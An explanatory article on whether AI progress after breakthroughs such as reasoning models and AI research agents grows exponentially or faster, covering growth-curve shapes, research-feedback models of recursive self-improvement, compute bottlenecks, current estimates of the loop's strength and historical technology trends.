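# Does AI progress after a breakthrough grow exponentially or faster?

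## Growth curves, breakthroughs and what is being measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2010s, and forecasters disagree about the shape of that improvement. Some expect it to continue at a constant percentage per year, which is exponential growth. Exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account that pays 1% a year. Others expect the percentage itself to rise once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. That growth would be faster than exponential, or superexponential. Still others expect a breakthrough to change the pace once and then leave it steady, and sceptics expect the returns to shrink.

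In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as a sequence in which each machine builds a more intelligent successor. The existence of such a sequence does not determine how fast intelligence grows. If each generation adds half as much as the one before, improvement never stops, but the total never exceeds twice the first step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore recast the argument as a question about how fast a system's intelligence grows when the system uses it to improve itself.

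Two recent breakthroughs make it possible to study the question with data. In 2024 developers released the first reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to work through a problem at length before answering. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls them a breakthrough in how developers train AI. Then, in 2025 and 2026, companies began to hand AI research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The developer Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models, though none can yet design and develop its successor unaided. The non-profit evaluator METR examined the effect on the company's pace in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Research agents are closer to Good's machine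 than reasoning models are, because they are both a product of AI progress and an input to it.

### The shapes of growth

Researchers usually draw growth on a logarithmic plot, where equal steps up the vertical axis multiply the quantity by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot, so any departure from it is easy to see as a bend.

| Curve | How it grows | Formula | On a logarithmic plot |
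|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds the same amount each month | y = a + bt | Rises ever more gently |
| Exponential | Multiplies by the same factor each month | y = a · e^(bt) | Straight line |
| Double-exponential | Its growth rate itself grows exponentially | y = a · e^(e^(bt)) | Bends upward, finite at every date |
| Hyperbolic | Its growth rate rises with its size | y = a / (T − t) | Bends upward and turns vertical at date T |
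| S-shaped (logistic) | Nearly exponential at first, then slows towards a ceiling K | y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))) | Nearly straight at first, then flattens |

Double-exponential and hyperbolic curves both eventually grow faster than any exponential. In a double-exponential curve, the growth rate rises by a fixed percentage each month. In a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate rises with the quantity itself, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity does that, so real growth must depart from a hyperbolic curve before that date.

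Growth curves often confuse readers when the data are already in logarithms. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted eight curves, from linear to hyperbolic, to several measures of AI. One measure was METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting the curves, so a linear fit means exponential growth in hours and an exponential fit means double-exponential growth.

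S-curves are hard to rule out early because their first half resembles an exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the time-horizon data that METR interprets as exponential. They concluded that the curve had already passed its inflection point, after which growth slows. Later data points were evidence against that fit.

### A worked example

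Fox reports that the time horizon doubled about every 7 months over several years. At that pace, a quantity that starts at 1 hour doubles ten times in 70 months and reaches 1,024 hours, roughly half a year of full-time work.

Now let each doubling take 10% less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used this rule for the superexponential case in their forecast of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. The first doubling takes 7 months, the next 6.3, the one after that 5.67. The time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

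7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Ten doublings now take about 46 months instead of 70. Twenty take 61 months and thirty take 67. Each doubling uses up a tenth of the time left before month 70. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never passes 70 months, and the curve reaches infinity at month 70. Rearranging the sum gives the quantity after t months as (1 − t/70)^(−6.58) hours, which is a hyperbolic curve in the sense that it has a finite end date.

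That date depends only on the length of the first doubling and the percentage (7 / 0.1 = 70), not on the starting value. A computational physicist's essay, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, used this to criticize Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, which supported *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives that year. Their curve started at 15 minutes with a first doubling of 4.5 months, so it reached infinity after 45 months, and would have done so even if it had started at one nanosecond. The critique adds that "superexponential" can describe many curves, and that the forecasters gave little justification for choosing this one or the 10% figure.

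This is a strong objection to precise dates. It bears less on the forecasters' reason for expecting some acceleration, which was that moving from one-month to two-month tasks may take less new skill than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. According to the critique, this is doubtful for language models, because far more worked examples exist for short tasks than for long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic were themselves unsure. Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth 45% each, Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%, and both gave a slowdown 10%. Those odds exclude any help AI gives to AI research. By their reasoning, a time horizon could grow faster than exponentially without that feedback, because long tasks resemble one another. Such growth would therefore not by itself show that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

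### What can follow a breakthrough

A breakthrough can raise a quantity once, after which growth resumes at its old rate. It can cause a trend break, a lasting change from one steady growth rate to another. Or it can cause compounding acceleration, in which each gain makes the next one come sooner. The table below shows each case for the 1-hour quantity, in hours, with the breakthrough at month 0.

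| Month | No breakthrough (doubles every 7 months) | One-off jump of 50% | New steady rate (doubles every 6 months) | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 24 | 10.8 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 36 | 35 | 53 | 64 | 116 |
| 48 | 116 | 174 | 256 | 2,028 |
| 60 | 380 | 571 | 1,024 | 363,000 |
| 70 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 3,251 | infinite |

After two years, all three altered curves are at about 16 hours. Real measurements are far too coarse to tell them apart by their values then. Fox, for example, reports a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 but says the true figure might be 16. The slopes already differ, but estimating a slope takes several data points, and new leading models arrive only every few months. By month 48, the compounding curve is eight times as high as the curve with the new steady rate.

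Only compounding acceleration stays faster than exponential over the long run. A jump raises the line on the logarithmic plot and a trend break makes it steeper, but the line is straight afterward, so growth is still exponential. A series of trend breaks, each steeper than the last, would also outpace an exponential, but only while new breakthroughs kept arriving.

Reasoning models are an example of how hard it is to tell a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress while the change is still under way. METR said that the training behind the faster pace since 2024 might be "a one-time boost from picking low-hanging fruit", as quoted in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing spending. If that happens, the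 fast period will amount, in the long run, to a jump spread over two or three years. Epoch AI, by contrast, found that reasoning models had brought both a jump and a steeper trend.

The answer matters more when AI agents do research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's assessment as showing that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. If the rate stays at that doubled level, it is a trend break, but if the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Which happens depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find.

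### Four quantities under one word

"AI progress" can mean any of four things. Computing power is the amount of calculation available for training and running models. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. OpenAI noted, for example, that a fixed amount of computation could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. Measured capability is how well models do on tests. Deployed use covers which people and firms use the models, what they pay and what work they get done.

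The first two combine into effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the reasoning. Suppose a new method reaches the same performance as the old one with a third of the computation. A developer who switches to it and uses as much computation as before gets a model that would have needed three times as much under the old method, so effective compute has tripled.

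Effective compute is computing power multiplied by efficiency, so their doublings add. If each doubles twice a year, effective compute doubles four times, a sixteenfold rise, and its growth is still a steady exponential. For effective compute to double eight times a year with no change in the growth of computing power, efficiency would have to double six times, three times its old rate. Cotra reasons similarly that if software alone has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, algorithmic gains must be arriving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

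The two factors are hard to separate because some methods save more computation as models get larger. In experiments reported by Epoch AI, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A company that only bought more chips would therefore record a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, causes a different distortion. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training computation, but the larger model had to be trained first. Such gains reduce the computation needed for existing performance but do little to improve on the best models.

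Measured capability raises a more basic difficulty because it has no natural unit. Computation is counted in operations and revenue in dollars, and both scales have a true zero, so percentage growth on them has a clear meaning. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares two popular scales for AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks, rises in a roughly straight line, while the time horizon rises roughly exponentially. The essay treats these as essentially the same picture with the vertical axis transformed. Epoch AI chose the ECI's zero and units by convention, and GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 after a change of scale, so percentage growth in the index is meaningless. The time horizon is measured in hours, which have a true zero but are a poor unit of ability. If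 capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined.

The essay concludes that no existing scale can settle how capability itself grows. Effective compute partly avoids this problem by expressing an improvement as the extra computation that would have produced it. Epoch AI assumes that capability measures such as the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Where this assumption holds, the ECI rises by a constant number of points per year when effective compute grows exponentially, by a larger constant number after a trend break, and by an increasing number when growth is superexponential.

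Researchers usually date a model by its public release, which can also distort the growth curve. According to rumour, OpenAI held GPT-4 for 7 months after its main training, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one. Lifland and Jurkovic took the shrinking delay as a sign of faster growth. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* replied that it is evidence against faster growth, because a shrinking delay fits the same improvement into less calendar time and makes public models seem to advance faster than the work behind them. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

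Deployed use can diverge from all of these measures. The number of customers can grow while the models stay the same, and a model can improve for months inside a company before any customer uses it. Revenue also depends on which firm is growing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd checked several indicators separately and found that the revenue of the leading AI companies did seem to be accelerating, because Anthropic had been growing faster than its rivals. Todd warned that Anthropic's growth might slow to the pace of the whole field now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

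## When a feedback loop outruns an exponential: the growth models

Most growth models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. It relates the rate of progress to research effort and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Depending on the values of a few exponents, growth can slow, stay exponential or become faster than exponential.

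### The research equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured as algorithmic efficiency. Let L be research labour and C the computing power available for experiments. Then

growth rate of A = k · A^(−β) · L^λ · C^μ

where k is a constant.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same research effort produces half as much percentage growth after A doubles. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers double the pace, but if it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of two teams that write the same paper, where the second copy adds almost nothing.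 The exponent μ (mu) likewise describes how much extra experiment compute helps.

With human researchers only, software can still grow exponentially, provided that the inputs keep growing. The growth rate holds steady when the gain from extra labour and compute exactly offsets the increasing difficulty:

steady growth rate of A = (λ × growth rate of L + μ × growth rate of C) / β

If labour and compute stop growing, software continues to improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

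Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. In other words, β is positive. AI research has used up easy gains too. For example, a developer can remove duplicated text from training data only once (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). For AI as a whole, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it had cost more research spending than the last, according to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

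A positive β means that research effort has to grow for progress to keep its pace. AI might supply that growth, so a positive β does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

### Closing the loop

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. With compute fixed, the equation becomes

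growth rate of A = k′ · A^(λ−β)

The outcome depends on the feedback strength r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each gain in software adds research effort faster than ideas become harder to find, and growth accelerates. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows.

The table shows the length of successive doublings of A, in months, when the first takes a year and λ is 1.

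| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 10.7 | 12 | 14.3 |
| 3rd | 9.5 | 12 | 17.0 |
| 4th | 8.5 | 12 | 20.2 |
| 5th | 7.6 | 12 | 24.0 |
| 10th | 4.2 | 12 | 57.1 |
| All ten together | 75 | 120 | 295 |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity after 110 months. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, so software keeps improving forever, but more slowly than any exponential.

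The feedback strength r determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, but not how quickly they do so. If λ is 0.5 and β falls in proportion, r is still 1.2, but each doubling is only about 6% shorter than the last and the curve reaches infinity after 214 months. Two forecasters who agree on r can therefore disagree by years about when that happens.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes two criticisms of this way of modelling. First, A measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of AI researchers whose ability never changes. Developers could also make each AI researcher more intelligent, so the result is something of a lower bound. Second, the equation can overstate growth, because a curve can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to go once around the loop shrinks towards zero. In reality, developers have to train, test and deploy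 a model before it can help build the next one. If that cycle has a minimum length, growth may be faster than exponential for a while but cannot become infinite at a finite date. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes this delay in its model, along with the possibility that only part of each gain survives the development process.

### When computing power keeps growing

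Holding compute fixed isolates the software loop, but AI companies add chips every year. Suppose that the computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers grows exponentially. If r is below 1, the growth rate of software no longer falls towards zero. It settles where the growing inputs and the AI's own contribution together offset the increasing difficulty of ideas. Write g for the new steady rate and g₀ for the rate before AI joined the research. The inputs that grow on their own still contribute g₀, and the loop adds r times whatever the software growth turns out to be:

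g = g₀ + r·g, so g = g₀ / (1 − r)

This result assumes that the number of chips running AI researchers grows as fast as human staff did before. That is roughly realistic. In the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect, staff at leading companies grows two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold.

Software progress becomes twice as fast at r = 0.5 and five times as fast at r = 0.8. In both cases, growth eventually becomes exponential again. If software efficiency used to triple every year, then at r = 0.5 it ends up growing ninefold every year, indefinitely. Growing compute makes software progress double-exponential at r = 1, while above 1 it only makes the explosion happen sooner.

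The approach to the new rate can look like an explosion. In the tripling example, suppose AI takes over all research at once, with r = 0.5 and λ = 1. Software progress is then 1.8 times as fast after one year and 1.98 times as fast after two. A curve fitted to the first year would show strong acceleration, even though the acceleration was almost over by the end of that year.

A doubling of pace, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, is therefore not by itself evidence of a runaway. A loop with r = 0.5 produces it and then stops accelerating. A loop with r = 1.2 also passes through it, after six doublings in the table above. Even without lasting feedback, a tool that doubled research effort once would double the pace at first, but the gain would fade as researchers used up ideas sooner. With β = 1 and software that used to triple yearly, the pace would be back to 1.2 times the old one within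 a year. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to see what happens to the pace after it has doubled.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Better software can increase the number of AI researchers, but not the number of chips for their experiments. How this affects the feedback loop depends on how well one input can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs replace each other easily if σ is above 1, but are complements if it is below 1, meaning that each is of little use without the other.

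The table shows the factor by which research effort increases as AI labour grows, assuming that labour and compute matter equally at first and compute then stays fixed.

| AI labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With σ = 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers would only double research effort, because they would spend their time waiting for experiments. The research equation above corresponds to σ = 1.

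Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the condition for an explosion with fixed compute in each case. If σ is above 1, the combined exponent of labour and compute, λ + μ, must exceed β, because a large enough workforce can make up for missing experiments. If σ is 1, λ alone must exceed β. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have started an explosion.

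Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computation and labour from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If firms responded by shifting their spending towards computation, the two inputs are substitutes. The estimate was σ = 2.58. But leading models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale required more computation each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of such experiments instead of raw computation. These experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries, yet firms had still shifted spending towards them, and the new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

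The same data thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether AI research needs experiments at the scale of the leading models. The data also include only 27 observations, one for each company and year. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. A wrong figure would not matter if the true ratio had been constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of 9 to 1, 27 times what Whitfill and Wu assumed.

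Tadepalli's 2026 model uses σ = 0.61, which measures how well one research task, such as writing code, can replace another, such as choosing what to study. It does not cover compute for experiments, which Tadepalli explicitly leaves out. The low σ seems to favour the bottleneck, but an explosion is still possible in this model because AI takes over more of the tasks as it improves, so the human share of the work keeps shrinking. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, likewise found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough. Such automation can make up for a shortage of human labour, but it does not help much against a shortage of chips, since automating the last human task creates no additional experiments.

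Compute could hold back progress in a second way if new algorithms only help larger models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which the amount of training compute limits how far better algorithms can raise capability. A company with a fixed number of chips would then soon stop benefiting from its AI researchers. The paper also suggests, more optimistically, that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies were building large models, and that they might find other methods if compute stopped growing.

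The disagreement about σ will probably persist until companies publish more. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the data behind the debate are unreliable and that experiments are the best way to improve them. A company could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

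### Estimates of the feedback strength

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. This works if progress has been roughly exponential. They assume that efficiency and inputs have both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1, the boundary between slowing and accelerating progress.

The estimated return depends heavily on which rate of algorithmic progress is used. Published rates range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With inputs tripling each year, these rates would put the return anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

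This return also covers labour and compute together, or (λ + μ)/β. It equals r only if AI labour can fully replace experiments. If σ is 1, r includes only labour's part. One estimate in the paper puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour's weight in research equals its share of spending, r is about 0.33 and software progress eventually becomes 1.5 times as fast. If labour's weight is a half, r is 0.5 and progress doubles in speed. If σ is below 1, the long-run pace follows the supply of compute, and extra AI labour gives no lasting speed-up. Uncertainty about σ therefore matters as much as uncertainty about the return.

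Tadepalli obtained a similar central estimate with a different model. The usual equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the alternative model, AI must become efficient enough to supply more and more labour and capable enough to take over more and more tasks. Each condition has its own return, which must exceed 1, and the lower return determines the outcome.

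Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and uses METR's time horizons to estimate the capability return at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. The share was zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The 49% is best understood as the chance of an explosion if experiments are not a bottleneck, so it is too high as an overall probability unless labour can replace experiments.

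### Davidson's models and the loops beyond software

Tom Davidson of Forethought has worked on these models since 2023. His first took computing power as its main variable. Better software gets more out of a given amount of computation, which allows more software research, which improves the software again. The essay *The AI explosion might never happen* reports his main result, a median of 2.9 years (80% interval 0.8 to 12.5 years) between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson noted that the software loop might either die out or run away.

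Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, focused on the software loop. They started from full automation of AI research by AI and asked whether the returns to software research then exceed 1. Tadepalli's model doesn't need that starting point because it uses the speed at which automation is spreading, which researchers can observe before automation is complete.

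Besides the software loop, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes one in which AI improves chip design and one in which it helps build more chips. There is also a financial loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more compute. Davidson and colleagues combined loops of these kinds in their 2026 model. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough to do so alone. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years.

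This qualifies the 1/(1−r) result, which treats the growth of compute as given. If faster software progress also makes compute grow faster, the new rate may not stay steady. But the additional loops pass through factories, power plants and investors, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Both results would be consistent with a growth rate that held steady for several years before rising again.

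### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback loop while humans still do much of the work. Two of the nine authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, presented the paper on METR's website in July 2026. They defined "self-sustaining acceleration" instead of "recursive self-improvement" because other writers use that term for anything from slight feedback to full automation. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

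According to Epoch AI's data, doubling effective compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points. The more capable model then increases research effort by some percentage per point. If the return to research is 1, doubling research effort doubles efficiency, so the feedback loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort. This requires about 15% more effort per point.

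To estimate how much each point has raised productivity, the paper compares two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown a clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency leads to 0.56 of another doubling. The loop is therefore too weak to sustain itself, but by the formula above it would still make software progress 2.3 times as fast.

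The 9% figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and making engineers more productive raises total research effort by a smaller proportion, because engineers are only one input. But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI accounts for more of the research effort, each improvement in AI should increase that effort by more.

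Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. If AI improves only one of two necessary parts of training, the other part eventually accounts for nearly all the cost, and the acceleration stalls. Some improvements have hard limits: a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts. They also find it plausible that AI will accelerate first in tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as optimizing code, and only later in the broader work that determines its economic value. Whitfill and Cunningham nevertheless concluded that the evidence for these limits was not overwhelming and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

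### Naam's argument that the loop is far too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that the loop "would need to be roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". His essay links to Cunningham and colleagues' paper as the model for its chart of the loop's strength, but the paper's figures of 15% and 9% imply that the loop needs to be less than twice as strong.

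Different assumptions about researchers' productivity can explain the gap. The table applies the paper's formula to three assumptions about labour's weight in research and two estimates of how much AI has helped researchers over the 16 ECI points. Each entry is the factor by which the loop would have to strengthen.

| Researchers' productivity gain | Labour is everything | Labour is half | Labour is a third |
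|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Twofold | 3.6 | 7.1 | 10.7 |

If labour's weight is a third, the result almost exactly matches Naam's range. These assumptions are reasonable, because the fourfold gain is probably too high and labour is certainly not the only input. Naam's figure is therefore a defensible estimate of the loop's average strength since early 2025.

But the result depends heavily on two other inputs. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the required strengthening falls by half. If most of the productivity gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, the current loop is about twice as strong as the average one. Together, these changes would reduce the required strengthening from 5.3 to 1.3 and from 10.7 to 2.5. The loop would still be too weak, but a few more generations of models might strengthen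 it enough.

A more serious problem is that Naam applies the argument even to fully autonomous self-improvement. The data come from a period when people still chose the projects, judged the results and did much of the work, so a better model improved only part of the research process. Once AI does all the research, better AI could raise the whole research effort, subject to the supply of compute. The strength of today's loop is therefore weak evidence of how strong a fully automated one would be. Estimates of r are more relevant to that question, and they centre near 1 if labour can replace experiments.

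In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October, Naam doubted that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains, which amounts to expecting a low λ and so diminishing returns there too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes on the other side of the debate, pointed out that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed. Making researchers faster does not lead to duplicated work as adding more of them does, so speed partly avoids the problem, but it does not shorten the experiments they have to wait for.

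Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of acceleration. About five weeks later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. A loop with a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength, as Naam calculated, would raise the steady rate of software progress by only 11% to 25%. If the faster pace lasts, and if AI caused most of it, as METR guesses, the loop is considerably stronger than that. Naam's estimate may still be right if the pace fades as the easiest AI-assisted gains run out.

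## Long-run records from other technologies and the world economy

Researchers have found faster-than-exponential growth in records of computing, world population and world output, some of which cover thousands of years. Several of the curves they fitted are now old enough to check as forecasts, and the most famous reached its end date on 13 November 2026.

### A century of information technology

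In its popular form, Moore's law is the claim that information technology improves exponentially. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), using six series of measurements. The series cover data storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five go back to the nineteenth century, and the technologies range from punched cards and mechanical calculators to optical cable and supercomputers. The team kept only record-setting results and fitted four curves to each series.

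| Curve | Adjustable parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Rejected in all six series |
| Hyperbolic | 5 | Better than the exponential in all six |
| Double-exponential | 5 | Scored worse than the hyperbolic curve in four of six |
| Two exponentials joined at a break | 6 | Scored better than the hyperbolic curve in five of six |

Doubling times became shorter in every series, so the simple exponential did not fit. The scores, which include a penalty for each extra parameter, were too close to rank the other three curves. The dates at which the hyperbolic curves reach infinity are too uncertain to be informative.

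The curves nearly coincide over the years with data but diverge wildly afterwards, so a forecast depends heavily on which curve is chosen. More than a century of records was not enough to tell the curves apart, so a few years of AI data are unlikely to be enough.

The double-exponential curve comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *Watching the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2007) describes how Kurzweil extended Moore's law back to machines that used electromechanical parts, relays and vacuum tubes, and found that the pace of improvement had been rising. Some of his equations also allow hyperbolic growth, but he preferred a curve that stays finite at every date.

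According to the investor Steve Jurvetson's *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), each technology follows an S-curve. Kurzweil's long curve joins these together, so it keeps rising only if a new technology takes over whenever an old one slows. It also depends on which machines and periods the analyst selects. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They partly addressed this objection by using data that other researchers had compiled and by using a statistical method to choose the date of the break. They still found acceleration, but no statistical method can show whether the next technology will arrive in time to sustain it.

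The S-curves are disputed. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews earlier studies and concludes that individual technologies improve at constant yearly rates in the long run, and that S-curves describe only short stretches. Overall progress could still accelerate if each new technology improved at a faster constant rate than the one it replaced. The computer scientist Jim Gray interpreted the history of computing this way in *What Next?* (1999). He estimated that computing performance per dollar doubled every 7 years before the transistor, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. If so, computing went through a series of trend breaks.

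It is not clear that another such break has followed. The economist William Nordhaus reports in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) that supercomputer speed grew by 82% a year from 2007 to 2016, doubling every 14 months. This is only roughly comparable with Gray's figures, which measure performance per dollar. Either way, assuming a constant rate gives good forecasts over a few decades. When Nagy's group later tested forecasting rules on many technologies, constant yearly improvement did almost as well as the best rule, according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors*.

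### Sudden jumps and what followed them

The research group AI Impacts looked directly for breakthroughs in technological trends and measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken on the old trend. A jump of at least 10 years counted as a discontinuity, and one of more than 100 years as a large discontinuity. The group called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to leave little doubt that the discontinuity was real.

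*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities across 38 trends. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Another five events caused robust jumps equal to 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and 48 more caused jumps that are less certain because the earlier trends were unclear. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. That share is an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends in the hope of finding jumps.

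The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that further fast progress is much more likely after a jump, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The count does not distinguish a lasting faster pace from a short spurt, and the survey has examples of both. The brightest artificial light improved by about half a percent a year until the 1940s and by an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years. The Egyptians raised the height of the tallest building from 13 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

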